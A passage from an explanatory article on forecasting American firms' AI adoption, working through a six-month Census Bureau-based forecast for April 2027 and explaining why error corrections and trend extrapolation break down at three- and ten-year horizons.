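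The corrected figure uses actual spending, which nobody knew before the launch, so it isn't a forecast. It does suggest that respondents' behaviour in the shop was a good guide and that the error came from the company's plans. The monthly forecasts were less accurate, with average errors of 18.6 and 44.4 percent before the correction. Harz and colleagues took the size of each market from existing sales data, so the method would be harder to use for a product that has no existing category.

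For today's AI tools, a free trial can replace the simulation. A survey about AI use in two years could use Urban's method by describing what a future tool will do and cost. It should include a familiar product, such as accounting software, to show how much the description inflates answers. The forecaster would still have to estimate how likely the described tool is to exist by then.

### A forecast of American AI use in April 2027

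The Census Bureau's figures are regular enough for a simple worked forecast. According to Kent Applied, AI use was 24.6, 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the three latest surveys, which cover late September to 1 November 2026. The average is 24.6 percent, centred on 18 October. The forecast is for the three-survey average six months later, centred on 18 April 2027.

The bureau asks about expected use in every survey, but its latest review of the answers ends in May 2026, so this example estimates October's expected use. Since November 2025, expected use has been roughly 3 to 4 points above current use, as in the Federal Reserve's figures for the end of that year. Adding 3.5 points to current use gives 28.1 percent. The actual October figure would be better where available, and each point it differs from this estimate changes the final forecast by half a point.

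Past errors suggest a correction, though only two forecasts under the broad "any business function" wording cover mostly separate periods. The forecast from November and December 2025 was about right. TechInformed reports a similar result from Highfill and Samuels: over 20 percent of firms in that quarter expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent were using it two quarters later. In the surveys centred on 19 April 2026, 19.7 percent of firms used AI and at most 23 percent expected to. In October, 24.6 percent used it, so expectations were at least 1.6 points too low. Taking the two errors as 0 and −1.6 points gives an average of −0.8, so the correction raises the new expectation by 0.8 points.

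| Method | Calculation | Forecast for April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 24.6% |
| Trend of the last six months | 24.6 + (24.6 − 19.7) | 29.5% |
| Raw expectation (estimated) | 24.6 + 3.5 | 28.1% |
| Expectation corrected by past errors | 28.1 + 0.8 | 28.9% |
| Average of the four | | 27.8% |

The correction would disappear if the forecaster also used the three errors from the old wording (+0.9, +0.9 and about 0), because the average of all five errors is almost zero.

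Those five expectations ranged from 0.9 points too high to 1.6 points too low. If the new forecast's error falls within this range, use in April will be between 26.9 and 29.4 percent. But if the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the six, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be the highest or lowest, and so fall outside the range of the first five. To reduce that chance to one in ten, the forecaster would need 19 past errors, or nine and a half years of non-overlapping six-month forecasts.

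Averaging is usually a safe choice, as the car and wireless data showed, but it would have done badly last time. In April 2026, the no-change forecast was 19.7 percent, the trend since late 2025 pointed to about 22.7 percent, and expected use was at most 23 percent. Their average of 21.8 percent was 2.8 points too low. A no-change forecast always pulls the average down while use is growing. Allowing for another miss of that size would raise the top of the range to almost 31 percent.

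### Why the correction doesn't extend to three or ten years

Repeating the 0.8-point correction every six months would add 4.8 points over three years and 16 points over ten, based on only two errors. Extending the trend is no better, because adding 4.9 points every six months would put AI use above 100 percent of firms by late 2034.

An S-shaped curve avoids impossible results, but it requires an assumed ceiling. The next table shows three logistic curves fitted to the same two figures, 19.7 percent in April 2026 and 24.6 percent in October. The curves differ only in their ceilings.

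| Assumed ceiling | April 2027 | October 2029 | October 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of firms | 29.0% | 39% | 40% |
| 60% of firms | 29.8% | 51% | 60% |
| 90% of firms | 30.2% | 62% | 89% |

The assumed ceiling hardly affects the forecast for April 2027, but it makes a difference of 23 points after three years and almost entirely determines the forecast after ten. Accurate six-month forecasts provide almost no evidence about accuracy at ten years, because they don't test the ceiling.

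Forecasters also have no long-range errors to learn from. The three-year expectations that Yotzov and colleagues collected will yield only one error, at the end of 2028. Collecting five errors from periods that don't overlap would take 15 years for three-year forecasts and 50 years for ten-year forecasts. The measure may not last that long, since the Census Bureau has already changed its question twice in three years. Correcting a predicted date instead of a level doesn't solve the problem, as the formula for receding dates showed with self-driving cars.

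For longer horizons, a forecaster can publish several scenarios and state the adoption ceiling and definition of use behind each. Surveys can help set the ceiling if they ask firms that don't use AI whether they could ever have a use for it.

### Whether AI expectations are too high or too low

Some evidence supports discounting firms' expectations. Researchers have found that consumers exaggerate their plans to buy new products and often don't follow through, and recent estimates by Texan firms were too high.

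A discount for unfulfilled plans should apply only to the expected increase in AI use, not to the whole forecast. In Sun and Morwitz's first computer sample, the number of buyers was 57 percent of the number of intenders. Multiplying the whole forecast of 28.1 percent by 0.57 gives 16 percent, far below current use of 24.6 percent. Discounting only the expected increase of 3.5 points gives 24.6 + 0.57 × 3.5 = 26.6 percent. But in the six months to October 2026, the actual increase was about one and a half times the expected one. Many firms that start using AI had not planned to, and the discount leaves them out.

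A forecaster could instead take six-month expectations as given, because the errors have been small and have gone in both directions. Correcting for an average error also adds noise, since the average comes from only a few surveys. If *σ* is the typical random error of a forecast and *n* is the number of past errors, the correction improves accuracy on average only if the true bias is larger than *σ*/√*n*. The five BTOS errors have a standard deviation of about one point, so the bias would have to exceed roughly half a point, but their average is close to zero. For the two errors under the broad wording, the threshold and the average error are both 0.8 points, so the correction in the worked forecast is about as likely to reduce accuracy as to improve it.

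The weakness of this position is that the errors seem to follow changes in the pace of growth, so firms' answers may be least reliable when forecasters most need them. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis advises forecasters of AI's economic impact to account for the "uncertainty and inconsistency" of business expectations.

The argument for raising stated expectations is that AI improves after firms answer the survey. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they more than triple in six months (2 to the power of 6 ÷ 3.6 is about 3.2).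 A firm that says in October that it doesn't expect to adopt AI may be rejecting a much weaker product than the one on sale in April. This resembles Sun and Morwitz's example of a computer maker that cuts its prices after a survey.

But firms may already allow for some of this progress, because the U.S. Census Bureau asks what they think they will be using rather than what they plan to buy today. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, while many firms use AI for marketing or other tasks that older models could already do. The Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, although models kept improving over that period.

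Knowing how fast AI will progress is also not enough to predict what will follow from it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they hold different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The study is not about adoption, but adoption forecasts face the same problem, because nobody has established how many more firms use AI when time horizons double.

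The latest forecast error is one guide to how much to raise the expectation. In October 2026, use exceeded the top of the expected range by 1.6 points. If improvements in AI explain that whole gap, adding 1.6 points to the new expectation of 28.1 percent gives 29.7 percent for April 2027. Discounting the expected increase instead gives 26.6 percent. The three figures span only about three points, so the direction of the correction matters much less at six months than the choice of ceiling does at three years.
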